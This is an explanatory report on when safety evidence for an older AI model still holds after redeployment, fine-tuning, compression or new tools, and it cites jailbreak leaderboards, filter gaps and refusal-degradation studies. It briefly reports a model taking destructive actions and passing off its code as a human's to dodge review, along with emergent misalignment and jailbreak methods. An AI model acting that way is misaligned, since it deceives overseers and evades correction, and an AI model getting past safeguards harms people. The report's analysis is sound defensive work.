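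Claims about how a model acts with tools are narrower still. Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, separately for coding, operating a computer and browsing the web. It also found problems that good behaviour in a job without tools couldn't have revealed. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. In one case, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

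The idea of lighter duty works best for claims about safe action. Most of these claims still hold when an organisation removes a model's permissions, because a model that can no longer send messages can't send a wrong one. They lapse when the organisation adds permissions, even if people consider the new role less important.

New evidence can also weaken a claim about behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from its models acting against its intentions as very low. It raised the rating to low in the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. An approver should check for a newer rating before copying one from an old safety case.

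### Protections outside the model

Reviewers, filters and permission limits belong to the old deployment, so claims about them lapse unless the organisation sets up those safeguards again. This seems obvious for the landlord's clerk but less obvious for protections that a provider supplies.

When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps switch to an Opus model, but a company that connects its own software to Fable 5 doesn't get this switch by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filter blocks the request, but the system returns the code that normally indicates success and records the block only as a reason for stopping. Carelessly written software could treat this as an empty answer, and if it were screening for dangerous messages, it might report that there were none.

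Older models can also have fewer protections around them. In describing a jailbreak test, Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 has no filters that block cybersecurity requests. The company sensibly matches its safeguards to what each model can do, but a customer who moves work from a new model back to an old one may lose a filter without noticing. The customer then depends more on the old model being too weak to do serious harm.

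### Inability claims

If a model's parameters make it too weak to help someone build a weapon, it should be too weak in every job. But testers can only measure the abilities they manage to elicit, so an inability claim may be harder to carry over than it seems.

Let *e* stand for one way of using the model, with particular prompts, tools and helpers, and let *s*(*e*) be how well it then does a dangerous task. If *E* is the set of ways that people have tried so far, the model's known ability is

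max<sub>*e* ∈ *E*</sub> *s*(*e*)

The inability claim is that no way of using the model would take *s*(*e*) above some harmful level. As people try more ways, *E* grows, and the highest known *s*(*e*) can rise but can't fall. An old model's known ability to do harm can therefore increase even though its parameters are fixed, whereas its measured accuracy may rise or fall in a new role.

How capable a model appears depends on how it is tested. When experts tested Mythos 5 on chemical weapons, Anthropic found that the model was more useful to people who knew more and were better at drawing answers out of it. It struggled to go beyond published ideas without specialised prompting, so testers who hadn't used such prompts would have rated the same model as weaker. The first testers of a two-year-old model had only the prompts and tools available then, so they may have underrated it.

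Some evidence suggests that better tools help old models less than new ones. When Anthropic let two models keep notes in files while playing a card game, Fable 5 improved three times as much as Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models also struggled with a Pokémon game even when they had helper programs, while Fable 5 finished it from the screen images alone. These results suggest that tools can't make up for every weakness, but they come from games, so they don't settle how much an attacker could get from an old model. An approver should ask how far below the harmful level the model scored, because better prompts could close a narrow margin but probably not a wide one.

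If testers find that a newer, stronger model can't do something dangerous, an older, weaker one probably can't either. The system card for Mythos 5 implies that Anthropic used this reasoning for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, concluding that they couldn't automate the work of top research teams because a more capable model couldn't. Developers can therefore get up-to-date evidence about an older model without testing it. This reasoning fails if the older model is better at the particular task, and developers can no longer use this reasoning once the newest models can do the dangerous thing.

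### Why Opus 4.8 receives Fable 5's sensitive requests

Anthropic has used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 since June 2026. It appears to be publicly relying on an inability claim, and Axios reported it that way.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic claims only that Opus 4.8 adds less danger than Fable 5 would, not that the older model is harmless. It says that models as strong as Fable 5 could give attackers help in cybersecurity and biology research that they couldn't get elsewhere. It calls Opus 4.8 highly capable and says an answer from it is "a far better experience than an outright refusal."

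The test results fit that reading. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyberattack tasks when its filters blocked flagged requests outright. When Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead, the results were about as good as Opus 4.8's own, according to the system card. Passing flagged requests to the older model is therefore riskier than refusing them, and Anthropic accepted that risk so that people with harmless questions would get an answer.

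Several things limit the risk, and none of them depends on the model being unable to help. Fewer than 5% of sessions involve a switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, which may also block the request. An attacker could also have asked Opus 4.8 directly, so the arrangement gives them little they couldn't already get.

Anthropic now sends Fable's flagged biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5, and only those about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Switching to a model that is better at biology would make little sense if the aim were to use one that can't answer. Anthropic is more cautious about cybersecurity. It kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's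 training, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports, but it still sends that model's riskier cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so it apparently didn't take the missing training as proof that Opus 5 couldn't answer them.

This arrangement shows that a developer judged one old model, with its own filters in place, to be an acceptable substitute for a particular new one. An organisation shouldn't cite it as evidence that old models in general are safe with dangerous requests.

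### How much carries over

There is a good case for keeping most of the old evidence. The model's parameters are identical, whereas retraining would have changed them. After two years, staff also know its faults, for example that it confuses two departments or mishandles dates, while a new replacement would have faults they haven't seen yet. General-purpose models have also been tested very broadly, and a job such as sorting mail uses a small part of what those tests cover.

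The new role may also allow a higher error rate. If the old tests found an error rate of 2% and the new role allows 10%, the model would still be acceptable if its error rate were five times as high on the new inputs. Habli and colleagues note that people expect more detailed safety arguments for systems that are more critical, novel and uncertain, and an old model in a minor role may be none of these.

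A fivefold margin may be too small, because the model that had difficulty with mixed-language messages misfiled them 20 times as often as messages in one language. Broad tests don't help much, since they mostly report averages and may include few cases like the new ones. Staff who know the model's quirks learned them in the old job, under the old instructions. The old safety case may also have been weak. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence on how well safety cases work as a form of regulation.

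On balance, the case for reuse is convincing about the model and weak about the system around it. An approver can usually keep what the old evidence established about the parameters, but has to argue afresh that this is enough for the new role. Aviation's three levels of credit are a convenient way to record the result. For the landlord's move from repair requests to general enquiries, the record might look like this:

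| Old claim | Credit | What the landlord still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns one of two labels for any message of normal length | Full | Check that enquiries aren't much longer |
| It puts no more than 2% of urgent messages in the routine pile | Partial | Test it on enquiries, including gas leaks |
| It misses urgent messages equally often in good and poor English | Partial | Compare error rates again on enquiries |
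| It refuses to reveal one tenant's details to another | Partial | Try it with the new instructions and recent jailbreaks |
| It can't send messages | None | Look at its permissions, which takes a few minutes |
| A clerk catches nine out of ten mistakes | None | Restore the check or show that the role is safe without it |

An old claim that gets less credit doesn't necessarily take more work to recheck. The permissions get no credit because they belong to the old setup, but the landlord can confirm them in a morning. The 2% claim gets partial credit and will probably take the longest, since someone has to collect enquiries and decide which were urgent.

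## Checking what was changed to fit the model into its new role

An old test result counts towards the new role only if the model now running is the same one that was tested. Organisations often adjust a model when they move it, for example by fine-tuning it on the new work or compressing it to fit cheaper hardware, but keep the old name. Providers can also change a hosted model without the customer doing anything.

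### Checking that it is the same model

A pinned version is a model called by an identifier that always refers to the same parameters. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every Claude model ID is pinned, even the newer ones that carry no date. Some earlier Claude models also have a shorter alias that refers to the newest dated version. Google moves Gemini model names ending in "latest" to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind the name chat-latest on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A company that tested chat-latest in September and redeploys it in December has results for a model that OpenAI has since replaced twice.

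Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found large changes between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to reason step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 classified nearly every number as composite and gave almost no reasoning. When asked only for a yes or no, the March GPT-4 scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall came from the June version not following the instruction to reason.

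A change in accuracy can also understate how much a model's answers have changed. On another arithmetic task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points, but 77% of its answers were different.

Pinning fixes the parameters but not the provider's software around them. Anthropic warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling (the step that picks each token) occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Some differences are larger. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed an image-encoding fault that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, although the models' names had not changed.

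An organisation that holds its own copy of a model can calculate a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if even one parameter does. A customer of a hosted model can't do this, but can save the answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with later answers. Some will differ by chance. If 6 of 200 answers differ in substance between two runs on the same day, but 40 differ a month later, something has probably changed.

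### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every training example is harmless and the change is far too small to create a new model under EU guidance.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Before and after, they sent the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the shares that got the most harmful score:

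| Model | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

New training consistently weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that it may overwrite the old safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

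Adding examples of refusals to the training data partly reversed the increase in harmful responses. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and reading comprehension, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions. On average, only the smallest model became more harmful. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before. Qwen-3-4b gave harmful answers to 27% of the questions before training on mathematics and 8.5% afterwards.

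Different training lengths may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. In the tests above, Qi and colleagues trained for one pass through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained for five, and found that safety generally got worse in the first two passes and recovered later. A company that trains for only one pass to save money could stop when safety is near its lowest. The models and training methods also differed between the studies.

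Testers can also mistake a model that answers poorly for a dangerous one. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models replied to safety questions with a single letter, and the judging model marked many of these replies as harmful. An organisation that trains a model to reply only with a department's name could have the same problem, so somebody should read a sample of the answers. The result can also depend on which questions are used. One model trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

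### Narrow training with broad effects

Testing refusals won't reveal every kind of damage. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes weakened refusals from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave across unrelated subjects.

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it did so in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing interesting behaviour. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed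 code as material for a security course. The model may therefore be learning from the apparent intent behind the examples, though researchers still disagree about the cause.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance can cause the same broad misbehaviour as training on flawed code. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers had used a model to generate the bad advice. Training on data written by people caused broad misbehaviour only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This is somewhat reassuring for a landlord who wants to fine-tune a model on old staff letters, a few of which contain bad advice.

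The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on flawed code and another on sound code, then compared the two to exclude damage that any fine-tuning might cause. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both of two training runs.

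The misbehaviour also appeared late in training. In the runs where it occurred, the last saved copy without it had already learned 93% of the task on average. Stopping there is a precaution that loses little of the task, but one model stopped early still behaved much like the fully trained version when testers used adversarial prompts. Stopping early may also be the wrong choice for harmless data, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw recovery in later passes. There is no general rule for when to stop, so the organisation has to test the copy it will use.

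Further training can reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour in a model trained on flawed code. However, in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a model seemed to recover immediately, but the effect depended largely on the lengths of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push the model into misbehaviour and back. An approver should treat a repaired model as another changed model and test it again.

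### Lower numerical precision

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A number stored in *b* bits can take 2<sup>*b*</sup> values. In the simplest scheme, if the original numbers span a range *R*, the gap between neighbouring values is

*R* / (2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1)

If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, the gap between adjacent values that can be stored is about 0.008 with 8 bits and 0.13 with 4. A model with 7 billion parameters shrinks from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter to about 3.5 at 4 bits, which is attractive for a job that doesn't justify expensive hardware.

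People often check a compressed model by testing whether it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this check on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while writing quality stayed about the same or improved. In the worst case, a small Llama model's refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points while its quality score rose by 8 points.

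In formats that kept five or more bits per parameter, the refusal rate, as scored by a judging model, changed by no more than 3 points. One common 4-bit format also stayed within 3 points, but two others caused seven of the ten failures. An approver therefore needs to know the exact format as well as the number of bits.

Compression can affect refusals even when nobody touches the parameters. While a model writes, the server keeps a cache of intermediate numbers about the conversation so far, and operators often compress it. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on 11 models, measuring

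flip rate = (requests refused before but answered now) / (requests refused before)

The flip rate, which is the share of a model's original refusals that become answers, can reveal changes that the overall refusal rate doesn't show. If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests both before and after compression, but now answers 8 that it originally refused, the flip rate is 10% (8 of 80).

Storing a model's cache at lower precision can make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, and a hash of the parameters won't detect the change because the parameters stay the same. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, although its ability to predict ordinary text was almost unchanged. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 90.3%. Gemma-2-9B stayed safe down to 3 bits, then answered 91.8% at 2 bits. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models,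 a Qwen model answered 30.3% of the requests it had refused under one standard 8-bit setting and 7.1% under a more precise 8-bit setting.

Xu and colleagues explain that refusals depend on a small and often weak part of the signals inside a model, which rounding errors can obscure without much harm to the rest. They recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals by storing the vulnerable parts more precisely, and finding the right settings took about 35 minutes of computing. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a form of quantisation meant to restore refusals that fine-tuning has damaged, so compression doesn't always make a model less safe.

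Quantisation can also undo deliberate forgetting. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. If an old safety case includes a claim that a model has forgotten customers' personal data, that claim needs retesting on the compressed copy.

### Distillation into a smaller model

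In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. The smaller model has its own parameters, so this training alone is not enough to carry over any part of the larger model's safety case. Even a full set of test results for the larger model is only a reason to expect similar behaviour from the smaller one.

The training examples largely determine what the smaller model learns. If the landlord distilled his model using only tenants' messages and the labels "urgent" and "routine", the smaller model would have had little chance to learn when to refuse. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier research showing that distillation can also pass on misalignment.

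A claim that an old model cannot do something probably also holds for a smaller copy of it, unless the organisation trained the copy on outputs from a newer, stronger model. That training may have taught the copy skills the old model never had.

### New instructions and tools

Changing a model's instructions does not change its parameters, but it can change how often the model refuses. Qi and colleagues used different standing instructions in different experiments. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% of the same 330 requests, depending on its instructions. Old results for refusals and accuracy therefore need at least a spot check with the new instructions.

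New tools affect the old evidence about what the model does when it can act. Permissions may be easy to change while the system is running. Since October 30, 2026, OpenAI has let developers replace the whole list of tools in an agent's existing session. On the same day, it introduced an optional setting that lets a model, rather than a person, approve or deny some of an agent's requests to use tools. If the old safety case relied on the claim that an employee approves every action, turning on that setting makes the claim false, even though each action is still reviewed. A week earlier, OpenAI added a tool that lets an agent schedule its own follow-up tasks, so an agent that previously acted only when asked can now start work by itself.

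### Losing outside protections

A provider can monitor a hosted model, block some requests and update its safeguards. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) point out that a developer can't do this with copies that people have downloaded. They argue that a safety evaluation therefore doesn't transfer to versions that other people have fine-tuned, compressed or connected to tools. This is a sensible starting assumption but too strong as a general rule, because some changes, such as mild compression, have left refusals almost intact.

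Protections can also hide faults in what they protect. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs what happened.

AECL had reused software from earlier machines, including the Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. AECL left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

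The software had a timing fault. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, the program could miss part of the correction. The machine could then fire a beam at X-ray strength without the metal target that should have been in its path. After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. Students learning to use that machine had triggered the fault and blown fuses, but the interlocks had prevented any overdose.

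AECL left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, partly because it had tested the software extensively. It also noted, correctly, that software doesn't wear out. But the software had contained the timing fault from the start, and the Therac-20's good record had depended on both the software and the interlocks.

An AI model's good record can depend a lot on a filter, just as the landlord's model depended a lot on the clerk. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful answers and one reaches a customer in a year, the model has produced about 100 that year. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of complaints and also the log of what the filter blocked or a reviewer corrected, which is the same kind of evidence as the blown fuses in Chicago.

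### A record of changes

*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 people who build software on existing models and a survey of another 86. Most knew about the safety concerns but often did too little about them when choosing and preparing a model, and poor documentation made the work harder. A written record of changes helps with the documentation if an assessor can check each entry against evidence other than the project team's word.

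Suppose the landlord moves his model from an outside host to his own server when he gives it general enquiries. His record might look like this:

| Item | Change | Old evidence affected | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Fine-tuned on 3,000 old enquiries | Error rates, refusals and behaviour on unrelated subjects | Hash of the file, training data and settings |
| Stored precision | 16 bits to a named 4-bit format | Error rates, refusals and anything the model was trained to forget | Format of the file on the server |
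| Conversation cache | 16 bits to a named 8-bit format | Refusals | Server's start-up settings |
| Instructions | Rewritten for enquiries | Error rates and refusals | Old and new texts side by side |
| Tools and permissions | Can now read tenants' records | Claims about what it can reveal | Permissions on the account itself |
| Saved notes | Wiped | Results that relied on corrections in the notes | Contents of the store |
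| Outside filter | Lost with the old host | Harm rates measured with the filter on | Filter's old log of blocked answers |
| Human review | Clerk no longer rereads the routine pile | Share of mistakes caught | The clerk's account and the rota |

If an item hasn't changed, the record should give the evidence for that, because a blank line could mean nobody looked. The assessor also needs to know the order of the changes. If the landlord fine-tuned the model, tested it and then compressed it, his latest test results are for the uncompressed version, which he isn't using.

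The record may also show that some changes aren't worth making. The landlord might find that a server with enough memory for the 16-bit model costs less than repeating the tests on a 4-bit copy. He could then keep the model at 16 bits and have one fewer reason to doubt that the old results still apply.

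## Testing old safeguards against newer attacks

Even if the landlord doesn't change his model, its old misuse test results can go out of date because attackers keep learning. People post jailbreaks on forums and in code repositories, and others combine and improve them.

Let *A*(*t*) be the set of attacks that people know at time *t*, and let *k*(*a*) be the cost, in time or money, of making the model misbehave with attack *a*. The model's known resistance is

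min<sub>*a* ∈ *A*(*t*)</sub> *k*(*a*)

As people find more attacks, the shortest known time needed to break the model's safeguards can fall, but it can't rise unless somebody adds or improves a safeguard outside the model. Suppose the fastest attack known in 2025 took an expert seven hours, and in 2026 somebody publishes one that takes ten minutes. The shortest known time is now ten minutes, although the 2025 test report is still accurate.

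A claim that a model resists attacks therefore needs a date and a description of the attacks. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that none of 1,500 specified attacks worked reliably against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29, 2026. An approver can check how old that result is and whether newer attacks have appeared, but couldn't do so if told only that "the model resists jailbreaks."

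### Which safeguards a provider can still update

A pinned version keeps the refusals it learned in training, including any gaps in them. Training a gap away produces a new model, so customers who stay on the old version don't benefit. However, a provider can update filters outside the model for old and new models at the same time. An approver should therefore ask whether the provider still maintains filters for the old model, and for which kinds of request. Opus 4.6, for example, has no filter that blocks cybersecurity requests.

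Filter updates can be narrow. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because providers block widely circulated ones, so they wrote new versions that use the same underlying trick. A provider may truthfully report that it has fixed a well-known jailbreak while a reworded version still works.

The provider also has to hear about the problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

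Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies, so whoever runs a copy has to supply the filters. An attacker can also download the model an organisation uses, practise on it unobserved, and then use the finished attack on the organisation's system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies says open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

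### TechCrunch's tests of older Claude models

In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch asked older Claude models for sexually explicit writing, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Opus 4.6 complied with 10 out of 10 direct requests, according to Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026). Ten requests is a small sample, but a model that normally refused 30% of such requests would comply with ten in a row less than 3% of the time.

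An independent researcher in the UK developed a method that got past the safeguards of Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 over a longer conversation. Later models, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, resisted it. 鞭牛士Bianews' *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026) reports that TechCrunch asked an independent AI safety researcher to review its tests, and the reviewer found them reasonable.

The Opus 4.6 result is probably not due to ageing. A direct request is not a new attack, so the model may well have complied with such requests since its release in February 2026. It did well in other tests that year. In May the security company F5 ranked it third for resistance to common jailbreaks, with a score of 95.9 against the leader's 98.3 (F5 Labs, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, 2026). Both results can be right because a model may refuse some kinds of request far more reliably than others. An approver therefore can't infer from a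 high overall score that a model will refuse the particular requests that matter in its new role.

People were still using these models heavily. Begeek and Bianews both report figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. On its busiest day in August, Opus 4.6 handled about 1.17 million requests and 46 billion tokens there. Haiku 4.5 peaked at 5 million requests and 39 billion tokens. Both outlets retell TechCrunch's story, so they don't independently confirm the figures. The figures leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through other cloud services.

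The Opus 4.6 figures average about 39,000 tokens per request, which suggests long coding or agent tasks more than casual chat. OpenRouter's page for the model fits this, since the three public apps that send it the most traffic are coding and agent tools, though the fifth is SillyTavern, a roleplay app. In November OpenRouter still offered the model through five providers. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Dubach, 2026) gives February 5, 2027 as the earliest date Anthropic might retire the model.

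Anthropic replied that users can steer a long roleplay toward inappropriate answers, and that this is a problem across the industry. It said it strengthens its safeguards with each new model. It cited its own 2025 research, which found that sexual and romantic roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations. It also said the tests don't show similar weaknesses in areas such as cyberattacks, which have separate protections. In July the company had said it may respond to the mildest violations only by monitoring more closely.

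The point about separate protections is fair, and preventing biological weapons deserves more effort than preventing erotica. But stronger safeguards in new models don't help a customer still using Opus 4.6. The 0.1% figure is an average over Claude's conversations, and a company that builds a companion app on an old model will get a very different mix of conversations. The researcher had reported the problem by email and through Anthropic's reward programme for finding flaws, and received only automatic replies.

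### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The group measures resistance to attack by the average cost, in dollars, of finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on most harmful requests in a field.

The researchers broke public jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The test set had 72 requests for help with attacks in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 requests per field, then on another 24, and kept it only if it worked on at least half each time. A combination counted as universal if it then worked on at least three quarters of all 72 requests in any one field.

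These are the results for July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal, so a cost of $58 to find one implies a little under $4 per attempt. For cyberattacks alone, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at $24.

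These dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They may also make the weaker models look safer than they are. In a check against human judgement, the automated judge missed 24% of successful jailbreaks. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, though these attacks can work better against strong defences. AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI had found none. Only the first attacker has to pay for the search, since anyone who gets a copy of the jailbreak can use it for almost nothing.

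FAR.AI's researchers mostly ran the models at high reasoning settings, which generally make a model harder to jailbreak because longer reasoning gives it more chance to detect a trick. A company that gives an old model a minor job may choose a lower setting to save money, and FAR.AI's result may then overstate how well the model resists jailbreaks in that job.

FAR.AI's ranking compares developers' flagship models, but the researchers also tested three predecessors. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the successors to either model. Ten expert attacks were universal for biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four fields. On this test, an organisation would have been safer with a superseded Claude model than with the newest Grok.

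### Older and newer models compared

Some of the best evidence that newer models are harder to misuse comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Davies reports in a talk that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between versions released about six months apart. The institute's testers still broke every system they tried. Davies treats GPT-5 as recent, so these figures are probably about a year old.

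Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate engineering, not to more intelligent models. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Developers also put more effort into some subjects than others. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. A model that predates this work could resist biological misuse far less than its successor does, but resist other misuse about as well.

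Other tests have found successors that were easier to misuse. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to two generations of models from four developers. Professional testers had written the prompts to draw out illegal, deceptive or unethical content, and half included an image. People then rated how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had written it. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produced harmful content:

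| Developer | Older model | Success rate | Newer model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models refused outright less often, which may explain part of the increase. For OpenAI, the whole increase came from prompts with images, where the rate rose from 9% to 27%. On text-only prompts, it fell slightly, from 30% to 26%. The older model, GPT-4o, would therefore have been safer in a role that accepts images, but not in one that accepts only text.

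Different groups rated the two generations, so stricter raters in the second round could account for some of the change. The paper also gives lower first-round rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in its text than in its table, though the text's figures would make the increases larger. The more important limitation for redeployment is that Ford and colleagues used the same prompts in both rounds. This was the right way to compare models, but it can't show how GPT-4o would withstand attacks invented later.

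F5's index also shows uneven progress between versions. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 91.2, its successor 3.7 scored 84.9, and Sonnet 4 scored 94.2. In January 2026, GPT-5 scored 82.0, GPT-5.1 scored 81.2, and GPT-5.2 scored 92.6. In both families, the newest of the three models scored highest and the middle one scored lowest.

F5's scores from different months are not safe to compare. Between May and June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B fell from 92.4 to 77.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano from 91.5 to 74.7. By August both were above 91 again. F5 doesn't give a reason, but it probably changed something in its test, since models from unrelated companies fell and recovered together. An approver who compared an old model's June score with a new model's August score could mistake that change for a difference between the models. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards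 Against Biological Misuse* also points out that experts have not agreed on how to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

Developers' own tests can show a new model doing better than its predecessor on one subject and worse on another. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that in long conversations the model handled the subject of biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. When the model acted as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in deployment, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

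### Whether age predicts weakness

A model's age is a poor guide to how easy it is to misuse. In FAR.AI's tests, differences between developers were much larger than differences between generations, and in the institute's tests, the subject of the request mattered a lot. An approver who knows the developer, the subject and the state of the outside filters can probably learn little more from the release date. The main exception is a model from before its developer started investing seriously in safeguards. Timm and colleagues say the strongest defences they tested took more than a year of repeated work, and that earlier models from the same developers were much easier to break.

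As with accuracy, the date of the last test is more useful than the model's age. If a two-year-old model withstood current attack methods last week, that is better evidence than a launch report for a six-month-old model that nobody has tested since.

### When a weak safeguard is acceptable

A weak safeguard does little harm in a role where nobody has much to gain by breaking it. An employee who tricks the company's note-taking model into writing something obscene could have got the same text elsewhere, and the company's logs show who did it. In other roles, the surrounding software limits the damage. If a landlord's program accepts only the words "urgent" and "routine" from the model, a jailbreak can at most produce the wrong label.

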